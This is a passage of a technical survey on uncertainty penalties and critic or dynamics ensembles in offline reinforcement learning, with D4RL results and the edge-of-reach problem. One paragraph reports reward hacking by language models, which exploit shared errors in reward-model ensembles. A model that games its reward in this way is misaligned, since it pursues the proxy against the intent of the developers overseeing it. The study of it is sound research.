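where $V_\phi^\pi$ is the policy's value in the model with weights $\phi$. The second term keeps the model's predictions close to the recorded transitions. Where the data say little, the first term can change the predictions to make the policy's outcomes worse. The policy then trains against this model, and the two alternate. RAMBO's authors argue that COMBO's way of lowering values creates local maxima in the critic, where the policy can get stuck.

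This loss is derived from the worst-case return over all models that fit the data closely enough. If the true dynamics are among them, the worst-case return cannot exceed the true return. An assumption about the size of this set thus replaces MOPO's assumption about $u$. In practice, the weight $\lambda$ controls how far the model may depart from the best fit, and it too must be tuned.

ARMOR (2023) uses a worst case over models too, but it measures the policy against a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

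$$\max_\pi\min_{M}\left(J_M(\pi)-J_M(\pi_{\text{ref}})\right),$$

where $J_M$ is the return in model $M$. Choosing $\pi=\pi_{\text{ref}}$ gives zero in every model, so the best worst case is never negative. If the set contains the true dynamics, the learned policy is at least as good as the reference. The set can then be large without forcing the policy into excessive caution, since errors that affect both policies equally cancel.

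### Disagreement about value

MOBILE (2023) returned to ensemble disagreement but measured it in a different place. MOReL counts any difference between predicted next states, whether or not it matters for the return. MOBILE first converts each model's prediction into a target for the critic,

$$y_i(s,a)=r+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\hat T_i,\;a'\sim\pi}\left[Q(s',a')\right],$$

and penalizes the standard deviation of $y_i$ across the models. MOBILE's authors call this model-Bellman inconsistency.

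Suppose two models disagree widely about how far a robot has moved forward, but the value is the same at either position. MOReL may halt the rollout, while MOBILE subtracts nothing. If the models instead disagree by a few degrees about the robot's tilt, and the robot recovers from one tilt but falls from the other, MOBILE's penalty is large. This penalty is closer to the quantity $G^\pi$ in MOPO's proof, which also weights model error by its effect on value. However, $G^\pi$ uses the true value function and MOBILE uses the critic, so MOBILE's penalty disappears if the critic wrongly gives both tilts the same value.

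MOBILE estimates the target's uncertainty from sampled next states. *Deterministic Uncertainty Propagation for Improved Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats both MOPO and MOBILE as forms of pessimistic value iteration and argues that a feasible number of samples gives poor estimates of the target's mean and variance. The paper replaces the sampling with a deterministic calculation. This makes the penalty less noisy, but it still depends on the dynamics models and the critic.

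More recent work is moving away from penalties on individual state-action pairs. *VIPO* (2025) instead tries to improve the model by adding a loss that brings values estimated through the model closer to values learned directly from the data. The resulting model can still be used with MOPO's or MOBILE's penalty. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, as its title indicates, drops the explicit penalty.

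Two papers treat the dynamics as uncertain throughout training. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) criticizes penalties for relying on uncertainty estimates whose errors often lead to worse policies. It makes the dynamics model a random variable in the objective, so the algorithm accounts for how model uncertainty affects the long-run return. *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (2026) trains a pool of 100 models, maintains a probability for each, and draws a smaller active ensemble from the pool for its rollouts.

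These methods still need the models to differ where the data leave the dynamics uncertain, because reweighting the models cannot help if they all make the same mistake. Averaging over models also does not create caution by itself. In the example above, the three models' average reward for action B is 3.0, six times the true reward.

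## Whether disagreement tracks the size of the error

A disagreement penalty can correct only errors on which ensemble members differ. Researchers have tested whether disagreement tracks error in dynamics models by comparing penalties with true prediction errors in a simulator. Comparable tests of critics are rare.

### Common and individual error

At any state and action, the error of critic $i$ is the sum of a part that all the critics share and a part of its own:

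$$Q_i(s,a)-Q^\pi(s,a)=b(s,a)+d_i(s,a),\qquad \sum_{i=1}^N d_i(s,a)=0.$$

The common part $b$ is the error of the ensemble's mean, and $d_i$ is critic $i$'s deviation from that mean. Averaging the squared errors over the ensemble gives

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\left(Q_i-Q^\pi\right)^2=b^2+\sigma^2,\qquad \sigma^2=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N d_i^2.$$

The spread $\sigma$ doesn't depend on $b$ at all.

Suppose ten critics overestimate an action's value by 20 on average, with a standard deviation of 2. Their mean squared error is 404, of which disagreement accounts for 4. If their errors are normally distributed around that average, the expected minimum is $1.54\times2\approx3$ below the mean, so SAC-N, which uses the minimum, still overestimates the value by about 17. With 500 critics, the minimum would be about 6 below the mean. By Royston's formula, removing the whole overestimate of 20 would take about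 $10^{23}$ critics.

No choice of $\beta$ can correct the estimates for two actions that have the same spread but different errors. Subtracting ten times the spread would cancel the first action's error exactly. But if a second action also has a spread of 2 and the critics' mean for it is already correct, the same penalty would lower that correct value by 20.

### Where the common part comes from

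The critics in an ensemble usually learn from the same data. If a dataset has no example of the robot falling after a lunge, no critic has evidence that the lunge is bad. Luck in the recorded outcomes also affects all of them. *Spurious Correlation Reduction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Fu and colleagues, 2021) describes how an agent comes to prefer actions that look good only by chance, because the data contain few examples of them.

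One countermeasure is the bootstrap, which trains each member on its own random resample of the data. Each resample omits about 37 percent of the transitions, so a lucky outcome influences some members more than others. But resampling cannot add transitions that are missing from the dataset.

Ensemble members can also share errors because they share an architecture. *Deep Autoregressive Density Nets vs Neural Ensembles for Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Benechehab, Thomas and Kégl, 2024) distinguishes estimation error, which comes from a lack of data, from approximation error, which comes from a mismatch between the type of model and the truth. Members that start from different weights can reveal estimation error by making different predictions. But if no setting of the weights can represent the truth, every member will be wrong, possibly in the same direction.

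When critics share a target, any error in it passes to all of them. If the target is 5 too high, fitting it raises all the estimates by 5 and leaves their spread unchanged. MSG's independent targets avoid this, but its critics still learn from the same transitions and rewards.

If the reward labels are 0.2 too high at every step and $\gamma=0.99$, every critic that fits them perfectly overestimates the return by $0.2/(1-0.99)=20$, so the critics don't disagree despite the error.

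Ensembles of reward models for language models have the same weakness. A reward model predicts how much people will like a response, and developers train the language model to raise that prediction. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) compared ensembles whose members differed only in their fine-tuning seed with ensembles whose members were also pretrained separately. Separate pretraining worked better, and both types beat a single reward model. Neither eliminated reward hacking, in which the language model exploits errors in the predicted reward, because all the members shared some of those errors.

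### Ranking, matching and bounding

A penalty ranks inputs correctly if it is larger wherever the error is larger. It matches the error's size if one coefficient converts the penalty into the error at every input. It bounds the error if it is at least as large as the error everywhere. Take three actions whose values a critic overestimates by 1, 5 and 20:

| Penalties for the three actions | Ranks | Matches | Bounds |
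|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 | yes | no | no |
| 0.1, 0.5, 2 | yes | yes, with a coefficient of 10 | only after multiplying by 10 |
| 25, 25, 25 | no | no | yes |

An actor that maximizes a lower confidence bound can choose the worse action even when disagreement ranks the errors correctly. Suppose two actions have true values of 10 and 14, estimates of 30 and 15, and spreads of 2 and 1. The action with the larger error also has the larger spread. But with ten critics, the penalized estimates are 26.9 and 13.5, so the actor picks the first action, which is worse. The penalty coefficient would have to exceed 15 to reverse the choice.

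The methods described so far need different properties, and their proofs often assume more than their algorithms need in practice:

| Method | What the algorithm needs in practice | What its theory assumes about error |
|---|---|---|
| REDQ | An average bias near zero that varies little between actions | Independent errors with mean zero |
| SAC-N, EDAC, MSG | Matching, at least between actions in the same state | No bound on the critics' true error |
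| PBRL | Matching, at least between actions in the same state | A bound on the error in every target |
| MOPO | Matching, with $\lambda$ as the coefficient | A bound on the model's error |
| MOReL | Ranking, mainly around the threshold | A small model error on every known pair |

Deng and colleagues give a formal definition of the bound. Let $\mathcal{B}\hat Q$ be the target computed with the environment's true rewards and transitions, and $\hat{\mathcal{B}}\hat Q$ the target estimated from data. A function $U$ is a $\xi$-uncertainty quantifier if, with probability greater than $1-\xi$,

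$$\left|\hat{\mathcal{B}}\hat Q(s,a)-\mathcal{B}\hat Q(s,a)\right|\le U(s,a)\quad\text{for every } s \text{ and } a.$$

Subtract $U$ from the estimated target and let $\iota$ be the amount by which the result falls short of the true one:

$$\iota(s,a)=\mathcal{B}\hat Q(s,a)-\left(\hat{\mathcal{B}}\hat Q(s,a)-U(s,a)\right).$$

If $U$ is a valid bound, $\iota$ lies between 0 and $2U$. When the learned policy $\hat\pi$ picks the action with the highest estimate, its loss relative to the best policy $\pi^*$ is at most

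$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\left[\sum_t\gamma^t\iota(s_t,a_t)\right]+\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\left[\sum_t\gamma^t\iota(s_t,a_t)\right]\;\le\;2\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\left[\sum_t\gamma^tU(s_t,a_t)\right].$$

The term for $\hat\pi$ cannot add to the loss as long as $\iota$ is never negative. If $U$ is 3 at a pair where the estimated target is 20 too high, then $\iota=-17$, and each visit by the learned policy adds 17 to the bound on its loss, before discounting. The penalty therefore has to be large enough wherever the learned policy goes, but it needs to be small only where the best policy goes.

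### Six penalties against the simulator

A simulator makes it easy to test a dynamics model. One can set the robot to a given state, apply the action and compare the real next state with the prediction. Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, did this for six penalties, all computed from the same kind of ensemble:

- MOPO's penalty, the largest noise that any model predicts
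- MOReL's penalty, the largest distance between two models' mean predictions
- the ensemble variance, which adds the average predicted noise variance to the variance of the mean predictions
- the ensemble standard deviation, its square root
- the log-likelihood variance, which measures how much the models differ in the log-probability they give to a next state drawn from one of them
- the leave-one-out KL divergence, a measure of how far one model's predicted distribution lies from the combined distribution of the others

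In a transfer test, Lu and colleagues trained models on one D4RL dataset and measured their errors on other datasets for the same robot. In a second test, they examined the states that a policy reaches when it exploits a model. They trained policies in the model with no penalty, chose the five whose returns the model overestimated most, and generated rollouts with them in the model. They then replayed each state and action in MuJoCo to find the true next state.

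The table shows the correlation between each penalty and the mean squared prediction error, averaged over datasets. Rank correlation measures how well the penalty orders inputs by their error, while linear correlation also depends on the sizes of the penalties and errors.

| Penalty | HalfCheetah, transfer (rank) | HalfCheetah, rollouts (rank) | HalfCheetah, rollouts (linear) | Hopper, transfer (rank) | Hopper, rollouts (rank) | Hopper, rollouts (linear) |
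|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted noise (MOPO) | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.48 |
| Largest pairwise difference (MOReL) | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Ensemble standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.55 |
| Ensemble variance | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.55 |
| Log-likelihood variance | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| Leave-one-out KL divergence | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.10 |

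Lu and colleagues found that the ensemble variance fit best on one example Hopper rollout. Averaged over datasets, however, the standard deviation is best or tied for best in every rollout column, by a small margin. The last two penalties in the table did poorly, probably because they depend on the exact shape of each model's predicted distribution.

These results show that model-based penalties carry information about where a model is wrong, but they give less support to disagreement in particular. MOReL's penalty uses only disagreement and MOPO's uses none, yet their rank correlations along rollouts are almost the same. Combining the two kinds of information in the standard deviation raises the correlation by only a few hundredths. These small differences may be specific to deterministic simulators such as MuJoCo.

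The linear correlations are modest. With a correlation of 0.52, a linear fit to the penalty explains about 27 percent of the variation in squared error. Even a perfectly calibrated variance would not reach a correlation of 1, because it predicts the average squared error and individual errors scatter around that average. The penalties rank inputs fairly well, but the evidence that they match the size of the error is weaker.

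On HalfCheetah, the rank correlation between the standard deviation and the error falls from 0.82 on other datasets to 0.61 on rollouts from policies that exploit the model. Testing a penalty on existing unfamiliar data can therefore make it look better than it is on the states that such policies visit. The rollout test may also be too easy, because Lu and colleagues trained those policies without a penalty, so training did not push them towards states where the penalty is too small.

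The size of a penalty affected performance, as did its correlation with the error. Standard deviation and variance rank inputs almost identically, since one is the square root of the other, but variance gives much more weight to the largest values. When Lu and colleagues tuned the algorithm separately for each dataset, variance never achieved high performance on Hopper but brought significant gains on HalfCheetah. Their search selected either standard deviation or variance on nine of 12 datasets, MOPO's penalty on the other three, and MOReL's on none.

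A larger ensemble improved the correlation in some settings and worsened it in others. It sometimes raised the rank correlation while lowering the linear one. Penalties that take a maximum over models also grow with ensemble size, so a $\lambda$ tuned for one size may not work for another. The standard deviation and variance were much more stable.

### Model error or distance from the data

A penalty could correlate with error only because both grow with distance from the data. To separate error from distance, Lu and colleagues measured how well each penalty identified the rollout steps with the largest prediction errors, and then how well it identified the steps farthest from the data. They measured distance from each state-action pair to its nearest neighbor in the dataset.

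The table gives results for the ensemble standard deviation, averaged over Hopper and HalfCheetah. AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that the penalty is higher at a randomly chosen event than at a randomly chosen ordinary step, so guessing gives 0.5. Average precision is roughly the share of flagged steps that are real events, averaged over thresholds. Guessing gives an average precision equal to the share of steps in the data that are events.

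| Events to detect | AUC, model error | AUC, distance | Average precision, model error | Average precision, distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10 percent | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.38 |
| Top 5 percent | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Top 1 percent | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.18 |

The penalty detects large model errors better than it detects distance from the data, especially when the events are not extreme. It can be small far from the dataset if the model still predicts well there. This is the best evidence so far that an uncertainty penalty can do more than keep a policy near the data. A novelty detector such as SAC-RND's cannot distinguish unfamiliar steps that the model predicts well from those it predicts badly. Lu and colleagues suggest that model-based methods may succeed because they train on simulated steps that are unfamiliar but accurate.

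Penalties can also be low far from the data because of feature collapse, in which neural networks map very different inputs to similar internal features. If every member of the ensemble maps an unfamiliar input to features like those of the training data, the penalty is low whether or not the prediction is right.

The low average precision at the top 1 percent also matters for methods that use a threshold, such as MOReL. A value of 0.25 is far better than the 0.01 expected from guessing, but it still means about three in four flagged steps are false alarms. Lu and colleagues observed that prediction errors tend to come in spikes, after which a rollout can return to realistic states. Ending the rollout at every flagged step would therefore discard many usable steps.

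All these tests concern the next state, so a penalty that tracks prediction error may still not track error in the value estimate, which is the problem MOBILE addresses.

### One density model instead of an ensemble

Benechehab and colleagues question whether model-based methods need an ensemble at all. The usual dynamics model predicts the components of the next state with independent noise. Their autoregressive model predicts them one at a time, each given the components before it:

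$$\hat p(s'|s,a)=\hat p(s'_1|s,a)\prod_{j=2}^{d_s}\hat p(s'_j|s'_1,\dots,s'_{j-1},s,a),$$

where $d_s$ is the number of components in a state.

Suppose a state contains the sine and cosine of a joint angle, and the model predicts that the angle will be either 0 or 90 degrees. The possible pairs are $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$. A model with independent noise in each dimension can also draw $(0,0)$ or $(1,1)$, which correspond to no angle. An autoregressive model draws the sine first and can then draw a cosine that matches it. An ensemble of ordinary models doesn't solve this problem, because every member assumes independent noise, so they all share the resulting error and their disagreement cannot reveal it.

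To compare ensembles with a single autoregressive model, Benechehab and colleagues kept MOPO's policy training and replaced its dynamics model. The autoregressive model's penalty comes from its own predicted variance rather than from disagreement. For ensembles, they considered MOPO's penalty, MOReL's penalty and the ensemble standard deviation. They report that a single well-calibrated autoregressive model predicted the dynamics better and led to better policies on D4RL. They also conclude that one-step-ahead calibration is important for the final policy.

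This agrees with Lu and colleagues' finding that predicted noise is almost as informative as disagreement, but both results come from deterministic simulators. In a random environment, a single model's variance would combine that randomness with the model's uncertainty from limited data, and Benechehab and colleagues accept that ensembles help separate the two. Training also doesn't determine a single model's variance far from the data.

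### Critics against measured returns

Checking a critic's estimate of an action's value takes a whole rollout, while checking a dynamics model's prediction takes only one step. The computation is still manageable. With a deterministic policy in MuJoCo, one rollout of 1,000 steps is enough, since at $\gamma=0.99$ any later reward would have a weight below 0.0001. Testing 1,000 state-action pairs would take a million simulator steps, about as many as an ordinary online training run.

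Few experiments compare the critics' spread with their measured error at individual state-action pairs, as Lu and colleagues did for dynamics models. The REDQ experiments instead measured the bias of the ensemble's mean, and those on SAC-N, EDAC and PBRL compared the spread for different kinds of action.

Jeong, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Conservative Bayesian Model-Based Value Expansion for Offline Policy Optimization*, did compare pessimistic values with measured returns. Their method, CBOP, uses an ensemble of critics and an ensemble of dynamics models. For each transition, it simulates $h$ further steps, for every $h$ from 0 to $H$, and adds the critics' estimate at the last state. The result is $H+1$ estimates of the same value, with means $\mu_h$ and standard deviations $\sigma_h$. CBOP weights each by its precision:

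$$\mu=\sigma^2\sum_{h=0}^{H}\frac{\mu_h}{\sigma_h^2},\qquad \frac{1}{\sigma^2}=\sum_{h=0}^{H}\frac{1}{\sigma_h^2}.$$

It then trains the critics towards the lower confidence bound $\mu-\psi\sigma$, where $\psi$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Jeong and colleagues tested the predicted values by sampling states from three Hopper datasets, running the learned policy from each state to the end of the episode, and subtracting the discounted return from the predicted value. They used CQL for comparison.

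| Dataset | CQL, mean difference | CQL, highest difference | CBOP, mean difference | CBOP, highest difference | CBOP's normalized score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hopper-medium | −62 | −3 | −56 | −16 | 102.6 |
| hopper-medium-replay | −143 | −29 | −172 | −39 | 104.3 |
| hopper-medium-expert | −80 | −5 | −114 | −11 | 111.6 |

Even the highest differences are negative, so neither method overestimated the value at any sampled state. But an underestimate of 172 is about half the true value, since an expert-level Hopper policy earns roughly 3,300 over 1,000 steps, or about 330 after discounting. CBOP's policy still performed at expert level.

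The underestimates vary widely between states on medium-replay, from 39 to well over 172, though the actor only compares actions within a state. The experiment shows that CBOP's values stay below the true ones on states from the data, but not that CBOP subtracts more where the error is larger. CQL passed the same test without estimating uncertainty.

CBOP's formula can also make the penalty too small when the estimates share an error. It treats the $H+1$ estimates as conditionally independent, although they come from the same critics and dynamics models. If eleven estimates each have a standard deviation of 2, the formula gives $\sigma=2/\sqrt{11}\approx0.6$, so the penalty is less than a third of what any single estimate would receive. If all eleven are also 20 too high, their weighted mean is still 20 too high.

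Deng and colleagues give a different reason to doubt that the critics' spread tracks their error. Their own method, SCORE, trains each critic on its own target minus a multiple of the ensemble's spread, and its convergence proof assumes that this penalty is a valid uncertainty quantifier. But they report that a bootstrapped ensemble alone does not produce good enough uncertainty estimates. They therefore add a behavior-cloning term to the actor's objective and gradually reduce its weight, which keeps the policy near the dataset's actions early in training.

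On hopper-medium, the critics' spread rose rapidly without this term and then swung between enormous values. With the term, the spread rose at first, then stabilized and slowly declined. Both runs used the same dataset, so the difference comes from the actions the policy proposed during training. The spread therefore depends on the policy's history as well as on how much information the data contain about an action.

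After training on medium-replay data, SCORE's critics generally disagreed less on samples from that dataset than on samples from expert data. The separation was clearer on HalfCheetah than on Hopper or Walker2d. Deng and colleagues suggest that the replay data for Hopper and Walker2d may already cover much of what an expert does, which would explain why SCORE learns good policies from that data. This fits the idea that disagreement measures lack of data, but the test, like the one on SAC-N's penalty, compares groups of inputs without measuring value errors.

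### A floor for shared fluctuations

Zou, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *CARE-VI*, build a correction for common error into an online actor-critic method. CARE-VI samples several candidate actions at the next state and uses the best of them to improve the target. Two critics score each candidate by their mean estimate minus a multiple of their disagreement $d=|Q_1-Q_2|$. Zou and colleagues note that this disagreement cannot represent a fluctuation that both critics share, so they add a fixed floor $\varepsilon$ to the assumed uncertainty of each score:

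$$\sqrt{\frac{d^2}{4}+\varepsilon^2}.$$

For two critics whose scores differ by $d$, the standard deviation is $d/2$, so without a floor the uncertainty would be zero whenever they agreed exactly. The floor makes CARE-VI slower to rule out candidates. With ten candidates, a failure probability of 10 percent and CARE-VI's floor of 0.05, two candidates' scores must differ by more than about 0.33 before the method treats the difference as real, even if the critics agree exactly on both.

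Zou and colleagues tested the floor on synthetic Gaussian noise, including noise common to both critics, and it passed all 12 checks of tail probabilities and all 260 checks of moments. They did not test it on the errors of trained critics, whose shared part may be far larger than 0.05. The assumption behind the floor also concerns only random fluctuations around the average score, so the floor would not cover a persistent overestimate of 20, which would be part of that average.

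As a second safeguard, CARE-VI uses a third critic to check the value of the chosen action. The target uses the lower of this critic's estimate and the mean of the two scoring critics' estimates. In theory, this limits the overestimate to the smaller of two error bounds, one for the scoring critics and one for the third critic. But all three critics train towards the same target, so a large error in that target would affect both bounds.

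A one-dimensional example from Zou and colleagues shows when disagreement helps. The true value is $1-a^2$, so the best action is 0. Near $a=0.55$, where the true value is about 0.70, one critic overestimates by 0.45 and the other by 0.225. Their mean there is about 1.04, higher than the value of 1 at the best action. Subtracting their disagreement of 0.225 lowers it to 0.81, so the best action has the higher value. If both critics had overestimated by 0.34, their mean would have been about the same but their disagreement would have been zero, and the wrong action would have kept the higher value. The example also places the reviewer's largest bias near $a=-0.55$, far from that of the other two critics, but critics trained on the same target are less likely to differ in such helpful ways.

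CARE-VI had the highest mean return in all 12 combinations of three algorithms and four MuJoCo tasks, with three runs each. Removing any one of its three components reduced returns by 4 to 5 percent on average. These results support the method as a whole but don't test the floor, because none of the ablations isolates it.

### Conformal calibration and exchangeability

Upadhyay's UNIQ divides its ensemble's spread by a threshold that it gets from split conformal prediction. This statistical technique finds a threshold that a new error will exceed with only a chosen probability, whatever the distribution of errors. UNIQ sets aside 20 percent of the dataset and computes the absolute Bellman error of each held-out transition:

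$$\alpha_i=\left|r_i+\gamma\bar V(s'_i)-\bar V(s_i)\right|,$$

where $\bar V$ is the average of the ensemble's state values. With $n$ held-out transitions and an allowed failure rate of $\delta$, the threshold $\hat q$ is the $\lceil(1-\delta)(n+1)\rceil$-th smallest error.

The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the $n$ held-out errors and the new one is equally likely. With 99 held-out errors and $\delta = 0.1$, the threshold is the 90th smallest of them. The new error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has about a 90 percent chance of being at or below the threshold.

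A random split of the dataset makes this assumption reasonable for another transition from the same dataset. It fails for states that the learned policy reaches but the behavior policy did not, which are where the policy could exploit an error. Upadhyay acknowledges that the two sets of states may differ and mentions a weighted version of the technique as a possible extension. The weights would have to reflect how much more often the learned policy visits each state than the behavior policy did, which is hard to estimate offline. The guarantee also holds only at the time the threshold is computed, because the values change as training continues.

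Even within the dataset, the conformal guarantee concerns Bellman errors, while UNIQ applies the threshold to the ensemble's spread. Upadhyay argues that both should be small in well-covered states and large in unfamiliar ones. This assumption is plausible, but conformal prediction doesn't establish it.

In an ablation on hopper-medium-replay, UNIQ scored 59.3 with the conformal scale and 16.1 without it. The ablation used a single run, and the full method averages 101.6 over three runs on the same dataset, so much of the gap could come from variation between runs. A better scale may help because UNIQ becomes more cautious as the spread approaches and passes the threshold, but changing the scale cannot change which states have the largest spread.

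The calibration can also miss error that the critics share. If $\bar V$ is too high by a constant $b$ at every state, the offsets in the two value terms of the Bellman error nearly cancel, and the error changes by only $(1-\gamma)b$. At $\gamma=0.99$, overestimating every value by 20 shifts the Bellman errors by 0.2.

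## Good scores that accurate uncertainty does not explain

A policy can score well even if the penalty used to train it misses much of the error. The usual explanation for a good score is that the penalty kept the policy away from places where the estimates were wrong. Researchers have tested this explanation by removing things it depends on: the dynamics model's errors, the penalty and the reward. The scores often changed in ways the explanation does not predict.

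### Exact dynamics and worse scores

MOPO, MOReL and MOBILE all penalize uncertainty about a learned dynamics model. If model error limits these methods, a perfect model should make the penalty unnecessary and improve the policy. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* by replacing the learned model with the simulator itself. They kept the rest of the procedure, including short rollouts that start from states in the dataset.

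With exact, deterministic dynamics there is no model uncertainty, so every dynamics penalty is zero. Methods that differ only in their penalties become the same algorithm, and one set of runs can represent them all. The table compares MOBILE, RAVL, and the unpenalized procedure with exact dynamics. Sims and colleagues designed RAVL to keep working when the dynamics are exact. The scores are averages over six runs.

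| Dataset | MOBILE, learned model | No penalty, exact dynamics | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, exact dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| halfcheetah-medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 78.7 | 76.4 |
| halfcheetah-medium-replay | 71.7 | 72.2 | 74.9 | 77.3 |
| halfcheetah-medium-expert | 108.2 | 84.9 | 102.1 | 109.3 |
| hopper-medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 90.6 | 101.6 |
| hopper-medium-replay | 103.9 | 71.5 | 103.1 | 101.1 |
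| hopper-medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 110.1 | 107.2 |
| walker2d-medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 86.3 | 101.2 |
| walker2d-medium-replay | 89.9 | 7.9 | 83.0 | 86.4 |
| walker2d-medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 115.5 | 103.5 |

Perfect dynamics ruined the policy on all three Walker2d datasets and two of the three Hopper datasets. On hopper-medium-replay, the average score fell by about a third, and scores varied widely between runs. Two of the HalfCheetah scores barely changed.

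The decline also appears when the model is partially improved. On walker2d-medium-expert, the researchers blended the learned model's predictions with the true next states and rewards. MOPO failed as the blend approached the true values, even though they tuned its penalty weight $\lambda$ for these experiments.

### States that supply targets but receive no updates

Sims and colleagues trace the failure to the length of the rollouts. An online agent that reaches an unfamiliar state continues from there, and the critic learns from what happens next. A simulated rollout stops after $k$ steps, where $k$ is 1 or 5 in their D4RL experiments. This has the following consequences:

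1. A rollout produces transitions $(s_t,a_t,r_t,s_{t+1})$ for $t=0,\dots,k-1$.
2. Each transition updates the critic's value at $s_t$, using its value at $s_{t+1}$ in the target.
3. The last state, $s_k$, therefore supplies a target for the state before it but receives no update from this rollout.
4. Another rollout may pass through the same state at an earlier step and update its value there. If no policy can reach the state in fewer than $k$ steps from any starting state, the critic never trains on it.

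They call such a state edge-of-reach. Let $\rho_{t,\pi}(s)$ be the probability density of state $s$ after $t$ steps under policy $\pi$. With deterministic dynamics, $s$ is edge-of-reach if

$$\rho_{k,\pi}(s)>0\ \text{ for some }\pi,\qquad \rho_{t,\pi}(s)=0\ \text{ for every }\pi\text{ and every }t<k.$$

In the original definition, the second condition applies only for $t=1$ to $k-1$. It also has to cover $t=0$, because the dataset's own states receive updates.

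Suppose an agent moves along a line by at most 1 per step, the dataset covers positions 0 to 10, and rollouts start from those positions and last five steps. The agent can reach 14 in four steps and 15 in five. The critic trains on positions up to 14, but its targets use value estimates for positions up to 15. If it overestimates the value of positions between 14 and 15, the actor learns to move toward them, and no simulated step starts there to correct the estimate.

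Bootstrapping carries such errors back along the rollout, so an error of $\epsilon$ at $s_k$ can increase the error at $s_t$ by as much as $\gamma^{k-t}\epsilon$. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $k=5$, about 95 percent of the error can reach the starting state.

A constant error at the edge would shift the values by a limited amount, but the error can grow because the critic is a neural network that extrapolates. Raising its values just inside the edge also tends to raise them just outside, and those values are used to compute the next targets. Ignoring rewards, if the value outside is always 2 percent higher than the value inside and the discount factor is 0.99, each round of updates multiplies the estimate by $0.99\times1.02=1.0098$. After 1,000 rounds it is about 17,000 times as large.

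The value estimates did grow in this way on D4RL. When Sims and colleagues trained on walker2d-medium-expert with a learned model and no penalty, the estimates passed $10^{10}$. Values that large would require rewards of around $10^8$ per step. But the average reward in the model's rollouts was 3.96, the same as under the true dynamics, so exaggerated rewards in the model cannot have caused the growth.

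An and colleagues found a similar pattern without a dynamics model. Ordinary SAC with two critics collapsed on hopper-medium and walker2d-medium but not on halfcheetah-medium. Weak pessimism is enough on HalfCheetah in both settings, which suggests that both failures come from the critic.

### Correcting 0.4 percent of the states

Sims and colleagues built a simple environment to isolate the cause. An agent moves in a plane, and its next position is its current position plus its action. Training rollouts use the exact dynamics, start from random points in the square from −2 to 2 on each axis, and last 10 steps, while a full episode lasts 30.

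Returns rose for about 25 epochs. The policy then began to move towards untried states and actions, whose values the critic could overestimate. After about 160 epochs, it reached edge-of-reach states, its value estimates grew without limit, and its performance collapsed. The final policy moved towards an arbitrary point at the edge, regardless of the reward.

The researchers then supplied the correct values at edge-of-reach states and changed nothing else. This affected only 0.4 percent of the states over training and completely solved the problem, which is strong evidence for the mechanism in this environment. A practical method does not have the true values, so the evidence for the same mechanism on D4RL consists of the exploding estimates and ordinary rewards.

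### Critic disagreement as a detector

RAVL (reach-aware value learning) replaces the dynamics penalty with a critic ensemble. It trains every critic towards the minimum over the ensemble, as SAC-N does, and adds EDAC's gradient-diversity term. Ten critics were enough on every dataset except hopper-medium-expert, which used 30.

The critics never train on edge-of-reach states, so training does not bring their estimates into agreement there. In the simple environment, the variance across critics was much higher at those states than elsewhere, and RAVL behaved almost exactly like the version with corrected values. This supports using critic disagreement to detect states on which the critics have not trained. But detecting such states is easier than estimating the size of an error, and the experiment again compares groups of states rather than individual errors.

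The same ensemble has a different effect in model-free training. EDAC's critics train only on recorded actions, so they tend to disagree whenever the policy departs from the data. RAVL's critics train on simulated transitions that include the current policy's actions, so their disagreement stays high mainly in unfamiliar states. This leaves the policy freer to differ from the behavior policy.

RAVL scored higher than EDAC on halfcheetah-medium (78.7 to 65.9) and halfcheetah-medium-replay (74.9 to 61.3), while EDAC scored higher on hopper-medium and walker2d-medium. Over 12 D4RL datasets, RAVL averaged 77.3, EDAC 76.0 and MOBILE 80.0, all without access to the exact dynamics.

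RAVL needed retuning when exact dynamics replaced the learned model. On Walker2d, Sims and colleagues raised the weight of its diversity term from 1 or 10 to 100 or 200. The unpenalized procedure had no corresponding setting to adjust, because its penalty was zero at any weight.

### What the collapse implies about dynamics penalties

Sims and colleagues conclude that dynamics penalties work on D4RL mainly by accident. A model is usually less certain far from the data, where edge-of-reach states also tend to be, so penalizing uncertainty also discourages the policy from visiting those states. They found correlations between MOPO's penalty and the variance of RAVL's critics of 0.49 on hopper-medium-replay, 0.43 on walker2d-medium-expert and 0.27 on halfcheetah-medium. Even the highest means that one quantity accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the other, and the collapse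 with exact dynamics is much stronger evidence.

Their conclusion is compatible with Lu and colleagues' finding that dynamics penalties track model error, because a penalty can measure model error fairly well and still raise scores mainly by keeping the policy away from states the critic was not trained on.

The claim that every penalized method would fail is probably too broad. MOReL's rollouts can last hundreds of steps, so it relies much less on a critic's estimate after a few steps. With exact dynamics, training MOReL would be close to ordinary online training. For MOPO, the argument also depends on deterministic dynamics. MOPO's penalty measures predicted noise, so in a random environment it would stay above zero even with a perfect model.

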